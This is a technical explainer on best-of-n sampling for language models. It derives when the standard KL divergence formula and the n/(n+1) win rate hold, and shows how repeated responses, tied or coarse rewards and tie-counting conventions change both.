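The bound on the formula's error is correct but very loose. With L equally likely responses, it is about 48·L times the approximate gap between the formula and the true KL divergence. For n = 10 and L = 100, it allows an error of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's value of 1.403 nats.

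Most of the looseness comes from two steps in the proof. The first replaces D with the largest log ratio on the interval. That ratio shrinks in proportion to the interval's length, while D shrinks with the square of the length. The second drops a factor of b^(n−2), which is almost zero except near the top of the quantile scale. If the proof had kept this factor, the bound for L equally likely responses would be about n/L instead of 2n²/L.

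Beirami and colleagues cite the theorem to support their claim that the gap in their examples is small when n/L is small. The claim is true, but the theorem proves it only when n²/L is small.

A result from data compression fills this hole. In *Deterministic Causal Quantization with Bounded Error*, Cont and Heidari (2026) study how to store a stream of numbers with a guaranteed maximum error. They need to bound the KL divergence between a probability density and a coarser version that replaces the density on each cell of a partition with its average there. The gap in the best-of-n formula is a KL divergence of the same kind, where the density is n·u^(n−1) and the cells are the responses' intervals.

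Their lemma says that the divergence within a cell, weighted by the cell's probability, is at most the squared cell length divided by 2π², times the integral over the cell of the density's squared derivative divided by the density. For n·u^(n−1), the integral over the whole range from 0 to 1 is n(n−1)²/(n−2). When n is above 2 and no response has a probability above δ, it follows that

gap ≤ n(n−1)²δ²/(2π²(n−2)).

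This application of the lemma to best-of-n is also this report's own derivation. The bound has the same form as the small-gap approximation, but with a constant of 1/(2π²) ≈ 0.051 instead of 1/24 ≈ 0.042. Unlike the approximation, it requires neither equally likely responses nor a small n, but it still requires distinct rewards.

The table compares all these results for equally likely responses, where δ = 1/L.

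| L | n | Actual gap | Small-gap approximation | Lower bound from the top response | Upper bound with δ² | Upper bound 2n(n−1)δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0415 | 0.0422 | 0.0237 | 0.0513 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00042 | 0.00042 | 0.00003 | 0.00051 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.313 | does not apply | 1.313 | 5.07 | 1,980 |

If δ is no larger than 1/n, the upper bound with δ² is below 0.06 nats for every n ≥ 4. The formula is therefore accurate when n·δ is small, which is a much weaker condition than the published one on n²·δ. At n = 60,000, the published condition requires every response to be much rarer than one in 3.6 billion, but a maximum probability of one in 60,000 is enough to keep the error to about 0.05 nats, or half a percent of the formula's value.

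The new bound is still loose when the most common response scores badly. For the stock refusal with probability 0.5, it allows a gap of 0.83 nats at n = 8, but the actual gap is 0.005 if the refusal ranks lowest. Only the exact sum accounts for both the probability and the rank of each response.

### Long free text and short answers

For long answers to open-ended prompts, the formula is accurate at any n used in practice. Suppose each response has at least 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and no token has a probability above 0.9 given the text before it. Then no response has a probability above 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. At n = 64 the error is less than a millionth of a nat. At n = 60,000, where the formula gives about 10 nats, the error is at most 0.13 nats. Many tokens in real text are almost certain, so a real response may need to be several times longer to be this rare. A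 few paragraphs of free text will usually be long enough. Length alone is not enough, though, because long responses with tied rewards behave like a single, more likely response.

The bound can be much looser for short answers. If the best answer to a factual question has probability 0.9, the KL divergence is at most log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats for every n, whereas the formula gives 0.193 at n = 2 and 2.046 at n = 20. If a wrong answer has probability 0.9 and the lowest reward, it adds 0.9^n times the formula's value to the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence. This contribution is 0.25 nats at n = 20 and 0.004 at n = 64. The remaining answers to such a question are probably also few and short, and they add errors of their own.

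Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts on an instruction-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The prompts asked for the capital of France, a sentence rewritten as a yes/no question, the function of a computer motherboard and three tips on staying healthy. The reward was the log-probability of the response under the model itself. For two of the four prompts, including the one about France, the formula was well above a tighter upper bound on the KL divergence, even at n of about 20. The tighter bound subtracts the top response's contribution to the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence. The results were similar with a reward that favoured shorter responses.

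These experiments show that the formula can be substantially wrong for a real model at a modest n, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the four prompts by hand to illustrate the effect. They also rewarded each response for its probability, which makes the most common response the best one. This is the case where a common response causes the most error, except at the smallest values of n. The exact KL divergence for these prompts is unknown because nobody can list every response of a language model. The researchers estimated the top response's probability from 100 samples, and practical estimates of the KL divergence also have to rely on sampled responses and their probabilities.

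In a mixed set of prompts, a minority of short questions can account for nearly all the error. Suppose one prompt in four is a short question whose best answer is sampled with probability 0.9, and the other three call for long free-form answers. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.175 nats for every prompt. The actual KL divergence is about 3.175 for the long answers and at most 0.105 for the short ones, so the average is at most 2.41. The formula therefore overstates the average by at least 0.77 nats.

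## Why does best-of-n beat the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time?

Repeated responses lower the win rate as well as the KL divergence, but by much less. When draws never repeat and rewards never tie, best-of-n beats a fresh base response with probability exactly n/(n+1). If draws can repeat, n/(n+1) is an upper bound, and the win rate is below it by less than half the probability of the most common response, for any n.

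### Two derivations

Suppose we draw n+1 responses from the base policy, give the first n to best-of-n, and keep the last as the base model's response. The base model wins only if its response has the highest reward of all n+1. Since all the responses come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the base model wins with probability 1/(n+1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues use this argument to motivate the expression before they prove it as a bound.

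The second derivation uses the reward quantile. Without ties or repeats, the win rate is the average quantile of the selected response, which has density n·u^(n−1). Therefore

win rate = ∫₀¹ u·n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1).

Gui and colleagues first show that if a policy multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to f(u), its win rate is the integral of u·f(u) divided by the integral of f(u). They then substitute the best-of-n factor for f(u). Their theorem gives a win rate of exactly n/(n+1), under the same assumptions as their KL result, which rule out repeats and ties.

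| n | Win rate | Chance that the fresh response wins | Win rate added by doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Most of the gain in win rate comes from the first few samples. Once n is large, doubling it roughly halves an already small loss rate, while the KL divergence given by the standard formula still rises by almost 0.69 nats.

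### Best-of-n against best-of-m

The symmetry argument also applies when the opponent draws m responses from the same base policy and keeps the best. Best-of-n draws n of the n+m responses, so it has the highest-scoring one with probability n/(n+m).

Best-of-64 therefore beats best-of-16 in 80% of comparisons, although their win rates against the base policy are only four points apart. The win rate of best-of-n over best-of-m depends only on the ratio of n to m. Four times as many samples give a win rate of 0.8, and twice as many give 0.667. The win rate against the base policy approaches 1 as n grows, so it differs little between two large values of n. When draws repeat, both sides sometimes return the same response, which pulls the win rate towards one half.

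Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a setting in which a user picks a favourite from k responses, and users may disagree. The k responses beat a single response from the same policy with probability at least k/(k+1). This is a lower bound because Cai and Zheng count an identical response as a win for the k responses. The result also holds when users choose with some randomness, as in the Plackett–Luce model, where the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. It holds because the choice probabilities of the k+1 responses add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/(k+1).

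For every k, there is a policy whose k samples win at least k/(k+1) of the time against any rival model that gives one response, even if the rival was not the source of the samples. No method can guarantee more in general. If the rival draws ℓ responses from one fixed distribution, the best possible guarantee is k/(k+ℓ).

### The win rate as an average calibrated reward

For a model with repeated responses we need the win rate of each response separately. Suppose a response's interval on the quantile scale runs from F₋ to F. It beats the share F₋ of base responses, and it draws level with the share F − F₋, which counts half. Its chance of winning is F₋ + (F − F₋)/2, or

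calibrated reward = (F₋ + F)/2,

the midpoint of its interval. Beirami and colleagues call this the calibrated reward and show that the win rate of any policy against the base policy is the average calibrated reward of its responses. The original rewards affect the win rate only through these midpoints.

Best-of-n returns a response with probability F^n − F₋^n, so its win rate is the sum of (F^n − F₋^n)·(F₋ + F)/2 over all responses. In the earlier example with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the calibrated rewards (F₋ + F)/2 are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. With n = 4 the win rate is 0.773, slightly below n/(n+1) = 0.8.

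To prove the upper bound, Beirami and colleagues compare each response with the same interval, from a to b, in the idealised model, as they do for the KL divergence. The response contributes (b^n − a^n)·(a + b)/2 to the win rate. In the idealised model, the interval contributes the integral of u·n·u^(n−1) from a to b, which is n/(n+1)·(b^(n+1) − a^(n+1)). This second amount is at least as large because the density n·u^(n−1) never decreases, so when the largest of n uniform numbers lands in the interval, its average position is at or above the midpoint. The idealised contributions from 0 to 1 add up to n/(n+1), so the actual win rate is at most n/(n+1).

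Their formal check of the inequality holds a fixed and increases b. The difference between the two contributions is zero at b = a, and its derivative is ½[n·b^(n−1)·(b − a) − (b^n − a^n)]. The first term in the brackets is the area of a rectangle as high as the density at b, and the second is the area under the density between a and b. The second area fits inside the rectangle, so the derivative is never negative, and neither is the difference.

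We can also see where the win rate drops below n/(n+1) by counting copies of the selected text. Suppose the fresh response has the same text as the selected one, and k of the n draws produced that text. If we picked the winner at random among the k+1 copies, the fresh one would win with probability 1/(k+1), and by the symmetry argument the win rate would be exactly n/(n+1). The win rate instead counts the tie as half a win for the fresh response, which equals 1/(k+1) when k = 1 and exceeds it when k ≥ 2. The loss therefore comes only from cases where the winning text appears at least three times among the n+1 draws.

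### How far the win rate can fall short

Beirami and colleagues prove that the actual win rate differs from n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)/2 times the collision probability. If no response has a probability above δ, the difference is at most (n−1)·δ/2, so they describe n/(n+1) as accurate when n·δ is small.

This bound is loose. For ten equally likely responses and n = 10 it allows a gap of 0.45, but the actual win rate is 0.901 against 0.909, a gap of 0.008. An intermediate step of the same proof gives a much better bound:

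gap ≤ (n−1)/(2(n+1)) × (average base probability of the selected response).

The average base probability is at most δ, so the gap is less than δ/2 for every n. In the example with ten responses, this bound is 0.041. With δ = 0.001 and n = 60,000, the published bound is about 30, which is useless because the gap is always below one half. The intermediate step limits the gap to 0.0005.

A result from Gui and colleagues leads to nearly the same bound. They show that for discrete responses, n/(n+1) lies between the win rate that counts only strict wins and the one that counts every tie as a win. These rates differ by the average base probability of the selected response. Counting a tie as half a win gives a rate midway between them, which is therefore at most half that probability below n/(n+1).

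For L equally likely responses and n well below L, the win rate is below n/(n+1) by about n/(12L²). This estimate treats the density n·u^(n−1) as a straight line across each interval of length 1/L. With n = L = 10, it gives 0.0083, and the actual gap is 0.0082. With L = 1000 and n = 64, it gives about 0.000005, even though the 64 draws usually include a repeated response.

As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the highest-reward response. If the base model produces that response with probability ε, a fresh base sample ties with it with probability ε and loses otherwise. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, while n/(n+1) approaches 1, so the gap between them approaches ε/2. If the best answer to a factual question has probability 0.9, the win rate can't exceed 0.55, however many samples are drawn.

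The gap in the win rate is always below one half because best-of-n never does worse than the base policy under its own reward, and n/(n+1) is below 1. The KL gap has no upper bound. The table shows both gaps for ten equally likely responses.

| n | Actual win rate | n/(n+1) | Win-rate gap | KL gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.040 | 1.313 |
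| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 3.606 |

The win rate also depends on where the reward ranks a common response. With n = 8, the bound n/(n+1) is 0.889. For the earlier model that gives a stock refusal half the time and rare, distinct answers otherwise, the win rate is 0.888 if the reward ranks the refusal lowest and 0.749 if it ranks the refusal highest.

Training can create such dominant responses. Cai and Zheng examine Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model so that no rival beats it more than half the time. If a slight majority of users prefers one response to each alternative, the trained model always gives that response. Drawing more samples then only produces copies, so the win rate against some other response stays barely above one half no matter how many samples are drawn.

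### The selection reward and an outside judge

Both derivations let the selection reward decide the comparison too, and under a different judge the win rate may be far below n/(n+1).

If the selection reward is independent of the judge's ratings, the selected response has the same rating distribution as a response sampled from the base model, and the win rate is one half for every n. The n draws still include the judge's favourite of all n+1 responses with probability n/(n+1), but selecting by reward picks it only by chance. If the reward reverses the judge's ranking, best-of-n returns the judge's least preferred draw and the win rate falls to 1/(n+1).

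The win rate is still at most n/(n+1) when an outside judge picks the winner, as long as the opponent is the base policy. In any set of n draws, the one the judge rates highest does at least as well under that judge as any other. Sriraman and Block use this fact in their analysis of best-of-n, with the learned reward as the judge.

The win rate of best-of-n under the learned reward differs from its win rate under the true reward by at most n times the rate at which the two rewards disagree about a pair of base responses. A flipped order counts as a full disagreement, and a tie under only one reward counts as half. The bound holds because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the base model does.

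Under the idealised assumption, the true win rate is at least n/(n+1) minus n times the disagreement. With a disagreement of 0.1%, this lower bound is highest near n = 31, where it is 0.938, and it drops to 0.921 by n = 64. With a disagreement of 10%, it is below one half for every n. The true win rate may be much higher, since the bound covers the worst case, in which the errors lie among the responses that best-of-n favours most.

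Reward errors at the top of the ranking can greatly reduce the win rate. Suppose a reward agrees with the judge except that it ranks the judge's worst 1% of responses above all others. The two then disagree on about 2% of pairs, and the judge's win rate for best-of-n is n/(n+1) − (1 − q) + (1 − q)^n, where q = 0.01.

| n | Win rate under the selection reward | Win rate under the judge |
|---|---|---|
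| 4 | 0.800 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.803 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.520 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.082 |

Selection helps with 16 samples because the draws usually contain none of the bad responses. With 256, they nearly always contain at least one, and best-of-n returns it. The win rate under the selection reward keeps rising as n grows, so it doesn't show when this starts to happen.

Best-of-n can still be a good choice. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, its worst-case loss in true win rate is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible for any method that samples from the base policy and scores with the same learned reward. The right n depends on the disagreement, which developers would have to estimate from the judge's comparisons.

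Experiments can meet the single-reward condition by design. Gui and colleagues used one off-the-shelf reward model to relabel their training data, rank the samples and decide the comparisons with the base model. In a dialogue task, a model they trained to imitate best-of-8 won about 85% of the time, close to the 88.9% that n/(n+1) gives for best-of-8 itself. Because the reward model decided those comparisons, the 85% does not measure how often people would prefer the trained model's answers.

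Many evaluations also use an opponent other than the base model. Sriraman and Block mention AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares responses with those of a fixed model such as GPT-4. Against such an opponent, n/(n+1) is not an upper bound on the win rate. The win rate is 1 at n = 1 if the base policy always beats the opponent, and it may still be close to zero at n = 64 if the base policy almost never writes a response as good as the opponent's.

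## What happens when rewards tie or take only a few values?

The KL divergence and the win rate can fall below the two standard expressions when one response is common. The same happens when the reward function gives many responses the same score, even if the model never writes the same text twice. For example, a checker that marks solutions as right or wrong gives only two rewards. The assumption that rewards never tie makes a large difference for graders that use only a few scores, although Beirami and colleagues call it "fairly non-restrictive".

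### The probability of a reward level

Let F be the share of base-policy responses that score at most r, and F₋ the share that score below r. All n draws score at most r with probability F^n, and all of them score below r with probability F₋^n, so the highest reward among them is exactly r with probability F^n − F₋^n. This is the probability that best-of-n returns a particular response when all rewards differ, but when rewards tie, it is the combined probability of all responses with reward r. Assigning it to each of a thousand tied responses would count it a thousand times.

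The tie-breaking rule determines how the responses in a level share its probability. A program might choose at random among the tied draws or keep the earliest one. With independent draws, the two rules have the same effect. Each draw that lands in a level is an ordinary base-policy response from that level, and its place in the list has nothing to do with its text. The selected response therefore has the same distribution within the level as under the base policy. If a response has base probability b and its level has mass m = F − F₋, then

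best-of-n probability = b × (F^n − F₋^n)/m.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the factor (F^n − F₋^n)/m for random tie-breaking by following a single draw:

1. Suppose the first draw has reward r. Exactly j of the other n−1 draws tie with it, and the rest score lower, with probability C(n−1, j)·F₋^(n−1−j)·m^j.
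2. A random choice among the j+1 tied draws picks the first draw with probability 1/(j+1).
3. Adding up the products over all j gives (F^n − F₋^n)/(n·m), the probability that best-of-n selects the first draw.
4. Each of the n draws is equally likely to be the selected one, so the factor is n times this probability.

The *BOND* formula contains the same factor in a longer form.

The factor is the same for every response in a level, so the KL divergence depends only on the level masses. If Q is the best-of-n probability of a level, then

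KL = Σ Q × log(Q/m),

where the sum runs over the levels. The number of different responses in each level doesn't matter. Any result for distinct rewards also holds for tied rewards if we treat each level as a single response with probability m. In particular, log n − (n−1)/n and n/(n+1) are still upper bounds.

The top level now limits the KL divergence as a common top response did before. If the top level has probability mass m, the KL divergence is at most log(1/m), even if the model can produce unlimited different correct solutions. For example, if the model passes a set of tests 30% of the time, the KL divergence stays below 1.204 nats for every n, while the standard formula exceeds that value from n = 8 onwards.

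The accuracy of the standard formula therefore depends on the probability of each reward level. In the error bound of Beirami and colleagues, we have to replace the collision probability with the probability that two base draws have the same reward. If a checker passes half of a model's highly varied solutions, two draws are almost never the same solution, but they have the same reward half of the time. At n = 16, the actual KL divergence is 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 1.835.

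### Breaking ties by content

A rule that breaks ties by content, such as a preference for the shortest or the likeliest response, acts as a finer reward function.

When rewards tie, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model has two parts. The first is the KL divergence between their distributions over reward levels, which is the same for every tie-breaking rule. The second is the KL divergence between their distributions over responses within a reward level, averaged over the level of the selected response. Random tie-breaking keeps the second part at zero, and any rule that favours some tied responses makes it positive.

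Suppose a model passes a test with probability 0.1 and n is 16. With random tie-breaking, the KL divergence is 1.416 nats. If ties instead go to the shortest response and no two responses have the same length, no ties remain and the KL divergence is the full 1.835 nats. Best-of-16 returns a passing response 81% of the time under either rule, so the extra 0.419 nats make the responses shorter but no more likely to pass.

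The difference grows with n. At n = 1,000, about a hundred of the draws pass. Choosing one of them at random gives a KL divergence of 2.303 nats, while choosing the shortest gives 5.909. A developer who wants to stay close to the base policy should break ties at random, unless shorter or more likely responses are valuable enough to justify the larger divergence.

A program can also favour certain texts by accident. If it removes duplicates before choosing at random, a solution drawn twice is no more likely to be chosen than one drawn once, which favours rare wordings. If it stores responses in the order they finish and keeps the earliest, it favours short ones.

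Draw order also matters when the draws are not independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studies a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converts an image of a table to HTML and then revises its output seven times. The same model scores each version from 0 to 100, and the loop can return the highest-scoring version. Kim compared how closely the selected versions and the first versions matched the correct tables, on a scale from 0 to 1.

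| Rule for choosing among the eight versions | Change on 476 financial tables | Change on 272 tables from varied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, earliest of those tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest score, latest of those tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Highest score, random among those tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Random version, ignoring the scores | −0.014 | +0.003 |

On the financial tables, the versions got worse with each round of revision, so keeping the earliest tied version helped regardless of the scores. With random tie-breaking, choosing by the judge's scores did no better on these tables than picking a version at random. Kim concludes that the scores alone do not explain the gain from keeping the earliest tied version.

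### A pass/fail reward

For a reward with two levels, both the KL divergence and the win rate have short exact expressions. Let p be the probability that a base response passes. Best-of-n returns a failing response only if all n draws fail, so it returns a passing one with probability

P = 1 − (1−p)^n.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each passing response by P/p. It multiplies the probability of each failing response by (1−p)^n/(1−p) = (1−p)^(n−1). Averaging the logarithms of these factors over the selected responses gives

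KL = P·log(P/p) + (1−P)·(n−1)·log(1−p).

For the win rate, count a tie as half a win. A passing response beats the share 1−p of base responses and ties with the share p, so it scores 1 − p/2 on average. A failing response ties with the share 1−p and never wins, so it scores (1−p)/2. The average over the selected responses is

win rate = 1/2 + (P−p)/2.

The win rate therefore exceeds one half by half the increase in the pass rate from p to P. Since P cannot exceed 1, the win rate is at most 1 − p/2.

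With p = 0.1 and n = 16, P is 0.815. The KL divergence is 0.815 × log 8.15 + 0.185 × 15 × log 0.9 = 1.709 − 0.293 = 1.416 nats, compared with 1.835 from the standard formula. The win rate is 0.857, compared with 0.941 from n/(n+1).

The pass rate has a large effect on both the KL divergence and the win rate. The table shows both for n = 16, where the standard formulas give a KL divergence of 1.835 and a win rate of 0.941 in every row.

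| Pass rate of the base policy | Pass rate of best-of-16 | KL divergence in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.507 |
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.569 |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 1.416 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.550 |

Best-of-n changes little when problems are very easy or very hard. With a pass rate of 0.9, ordinary responses leave almost no room for improvement. With a pass rate of 0.001 and n = 16, all draws fail in 98% of runs, and a random choice among failures is close to an ordinary response. The KL divergence is largest at a pass rate of about 0.15, where it is only 1.50 nats. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard problems can therefore have an average KL divergence close to zero, even though the formula gives nearly two nats for the same n.

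Partial credit for failing responses raises the KL divergence at moderate n but has little effect at large n. Suppose p is 0.1 and the reward ranks all failing responses without ties, while all passing ones still tie. At n = 16, the KL divergence rises from 1.416 to 1.756 nats, because best-of-16 now picks the best failure when nothing passes. At n = 64, it rises only from 2.291 to 2.295, because almost every selected response passes. Partial credit doesn't change the limit of log 10, or 2.303 nats, which depends only on the probability of the top reward level.

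### A judge with five scores

Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and the base policy's responses receive these scores with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Then F at the five scores is 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.

With n = 8, the selected response has a score of 5 with probability 1 − 0.9^8 = 0.570, a score of 4 with probability 0.9^8 − 0.6^8 = 0.414, and a score of 3 with probability 0.017, while lower scores almost never occur. The formula for level masses gives a KL divergence of 1.070 nats, 11% below the standard formula's 1.204. As for single responses, the win rate of each level against a fresh base response is the midpoint of its interval. The midpoints for scores of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.95, so the overall win rate is 0.858, compared with 0.889 from the standard formula.

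The next table compares this judge with a pass/fail checker that has the same top level mass of 0.1.

| n | KL, pass/fail | KL, five scores | Standard formula | Win rate, pass/fail | Win rate, five scores | n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.673 | 1.070 | 1.204 | 0.735 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 1.416 | 1.617 | 1.835 | 0.857 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 2.291 | 2.292 | 3.175 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
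| 256 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 4.549 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.996 |

The additional scores matter most at n = 8, where often no response passes the pass/fail checker and one is chosen at random. By n = 64, the KL divergence and win rate under both rewards are close to the limits set by the top level, log 10 and 0.95. Once a response has the top score, further samples can only tie with it.

General error bounds are too loose to be useful for such coarse rewards. Gui and colleagues bound the difference between a discrete model and the idealised one for every policy that weights responses by an increasing function of their quantile. For best-of-n, their bound on the KL gap is n(n−1) times the collision probability, half the bound from Beirami and colleagues. Their bound on the win-rate gap is n times the collision probability. Their proof assumes distinct rewards, so for the judge we replace the collision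 probability with the probability that two base draws receive the same score, which is 0.285. At n = 8 the bounds are 16 nats and 2.3, while the actual gaps are 0.134 nats and 0.031. With only a few levels, calculating the exact values from the level masses is easier.

### Counting ties in the win rate

The win rate of a coarse reward depends strongly on what happens to the comparisons that end in a tie. There are four common conventions:

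- **Strict wins:** a tie counts as a loss.
- **Half credit:** a tie counts as half a win.
- **Ties discarded:** the win rate is the share of wins among the comparisons that don't tie.
- **Wins or ties:** a tie counts as a full win.

For a pass/fail reward with p = 0.5 and n = 4, best-of-4 passes with probability 0.9375. It wins if it passes and the base response fails, with probability 0.9375 × 0.5 = 0.469. It loses with probability 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.031, and the remaining half of all comparisons are ties. The four conventions then give these win rates:

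| Convention | p = 0.5, n = 1 | p = 0.5, n = 4 | Five scores, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wins | 0.250 | 0.469 | 0.764 |
| Half credit | 0.500 | 0.719 | 0.858 |
| n/(n+1), for comparison | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| Ties discarded | 0.500 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Wins or ties | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.952 |

The column for n = 1 compares the base policy with itself. Giving ties half credit or discarding them yields a win rate of 0.5, as expected. Counting ties as wins yields 0.75, so an unchanged model would appear to have improved.

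In every column, n/(n+1) lies between the rate of strict wins and the rate of wins or ties. This holds for any reward function and any model. We can prove it with the earlier argument that draws n+1 responses from the base policy and picks one at random as the base model's response. Let k be how many of the n+1 responses share the highest reward.

1. If k = 1, best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1) and loses with probability 1/(n+1).
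2. If k is 2 or more, best-of-n always has at least one of the top responses, so it can't lose. It ties if the base model's response is also one of the k, which has probability k/(n+1), and otherwise wins.
3. The probability of a strict win is therefore (n+1−k)/(n+1) in both cases, which is at most n/(n+1).
4. The probability of a loss is 1/(n+1) or 0, so the probability of a win or a tie is at least n/(n+1).

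Averaging over k completes the proof. The ordering that Gui and colleagues proved for distinct rewards therefore also holds when rewards tie.

By the same count, giving ties half credit yields a win rate of n/(n+1) when k is 1 or 2 and less when k is 3 or more, as with repeated texts. If ties are discarded, the win rate is at least n/(n+1), because there are n wins for every loss when k = 1 and no losses when k is larger. For a pass/fail reward, the number of wins per loss is 1 + x + … + x^(n−1) with x = 1/(1−p), which is 15 in the example with n = 4. Discarding ties never gives a higher rate than counting them as wins, since adding ties to both the wins and the total cannot lower the fraction.

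Some papers give n/(n+1) as an upper bound on the win rate and others as a lower bound because they count ties differently. It is an upper bound if a tie counts as half a win, as in Beirami and colleagues, and a lower bound for any real language model if a tie counts as a full win, as in Gui and colleagues. A measured win rate above n/(n+1) therefore doesn't contradict the upper bound if the experiment discarded ties or counted them as wins.

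How researchers count ties also matters when they evaluate the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference labels for pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs without ties. When each unresolved tie was counted as half, agreement was 55.2%, only slightly better than chance.

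### Exact KL divergences for tied scores

Choi and colleagues calculated exact KL divergences for real scores, which is possible when the set of responses is fixed. They used pools of 1,600 summaries, 430 to 2,820 translations and 1,000 stories, with existing ratings of each text. In their calculation, every text in a pool is equally likely, best-of-n draws n texts with replacement, and ties are broken at random. The pools are so large compared with n that drawing the same text more than once lowers the KL divergence by no more than about 0.001 nats, so almost all of the shortfall from the standard formula must come from ties.

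The table gives the median KL divergence in nats for each kind of score. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and each GPT-4o score combines several ratings by the model.

| Score used for selection | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.193 | 0.636 | 1.204 | 1.835 | 3.175 |
| ROUGE-1, summaries | 0.193 | 0.636 | 1.204 | 1.835 | 3.174 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.189 | 0.619 | 1.171 | 1.768 | 3.000 |
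| Human rating, stories | 0.166 | 0.560 | 1.059 | 1.592 | 2.563 |
| Human rating, summaries | 0.172 | 0.549 | 0.988 | 1.233 | 1.266 |
| Human rating, translations | 0.186 | 0.582 | 0.959 | 1.117 | 1.131 |

The standard formula is accurate for ROUGE-1, which hardly ever ties in this pool. But the pool mixes summaries of different articles, and ties are probably more common among summaries of one article. For individual human ratings, the formula is 14% to 26% too high at n = 8 and up to 2.8 times the actual value at n = 64. The KL divergence for translations levels off near 1.13 nats, which corresponds to about a third of the texts sharing the top score.

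In the most extreme cases, a single human rater gave the top score to between 85% and 89% of the summaries. This limits the KL divergence to at most 0.116 to 0.157 nats, depending on the case, and at n = 2 it was between 0.078 and 0.096. Despite this small divergence, best-of-2 raised the average rating by other experts by 0.19 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, because it avoided many of the few poor summaries.

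Choi and colleagues repeated the calculation with best-of-n selecting among responses to one prompt, as it normally does. At n = 64, the mean KL divergence was 1.207 nats for summaries and 1.117 for stories. The pools contain few texts per prompt, so drawing the same text repeatedly also lowers the KL divergence, which makes the effect of ties harder to isolate. On 5.8% of the summary prompts and 3.0% of the story prompts, all or almost all candidates had the same score, and the KL divergence stayed at or below 0.10 even at large n.

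### How often do rewards tie?

Ties are common when a language model acts as the judge. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 66.5% of pairs of comparable responses, it gave both responses the same score. In 99% of groups of four responses to the same prompt, at least two shared the highest score. The reference labels tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so they did not tie on most of the pairs that the judge scored equally.

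The KL divergence depends on which scores are common as well as on the tie rate. A reward with two levels and a tie rate of 66.5% must have level masses of 0.787 and 0.213. At n = 4, the KL divergence is 0.227 nats if the higher score is the common one and 0.379 nats if it is the rare one, while the standard formula gives 0.636 nats. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because Landesberg's four responses came from three different model configurations instead of one base policy.

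Kim found somewhat lower tie rates for table recognition, where the judge's 0–100 scores tied on 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs with different outputs. Even when one output was clearly closer to the correct table (similarity at least 0.05 higher), the scores tied on 23.6% to 42.2% of pairs.

Judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale, where ties limit the KL divergence most. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the responses people preferred nearly always scored high, often above 8 on a 1-to-10 scale. The responses they rejected scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent.

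Several changes to the scoring reduce ties:

- **Comparing pairs directly.** When Landesberg asked the same judge which of two responses was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 matched pairs. The gain over a random choice rose from 21% to 61% of what perfect selection would achieve. Landesberg cautions that the improvement is not universal for groups of four.
- **Using more of the judge's probability distribution.** *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of turning a judge's probabilities for each score into one number. Moving from 9 to 99 possible scores greatly reduced ties for most discrete methods, but not when the method took the most likely score. A judge that answers at temperature 0 comes close to doing the latter, which may be why Landesberg's used so few of its 101 values.
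- **Adding up many criteria.** One team in the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) scored reports on about twenty weighted criteria for each question. The weighted total gave continuous scores without ties.

These changes bring the KL divergence closer to the standard formula because they give best-of-n more reward differences to select on, but those differences aren't necessarily correct.

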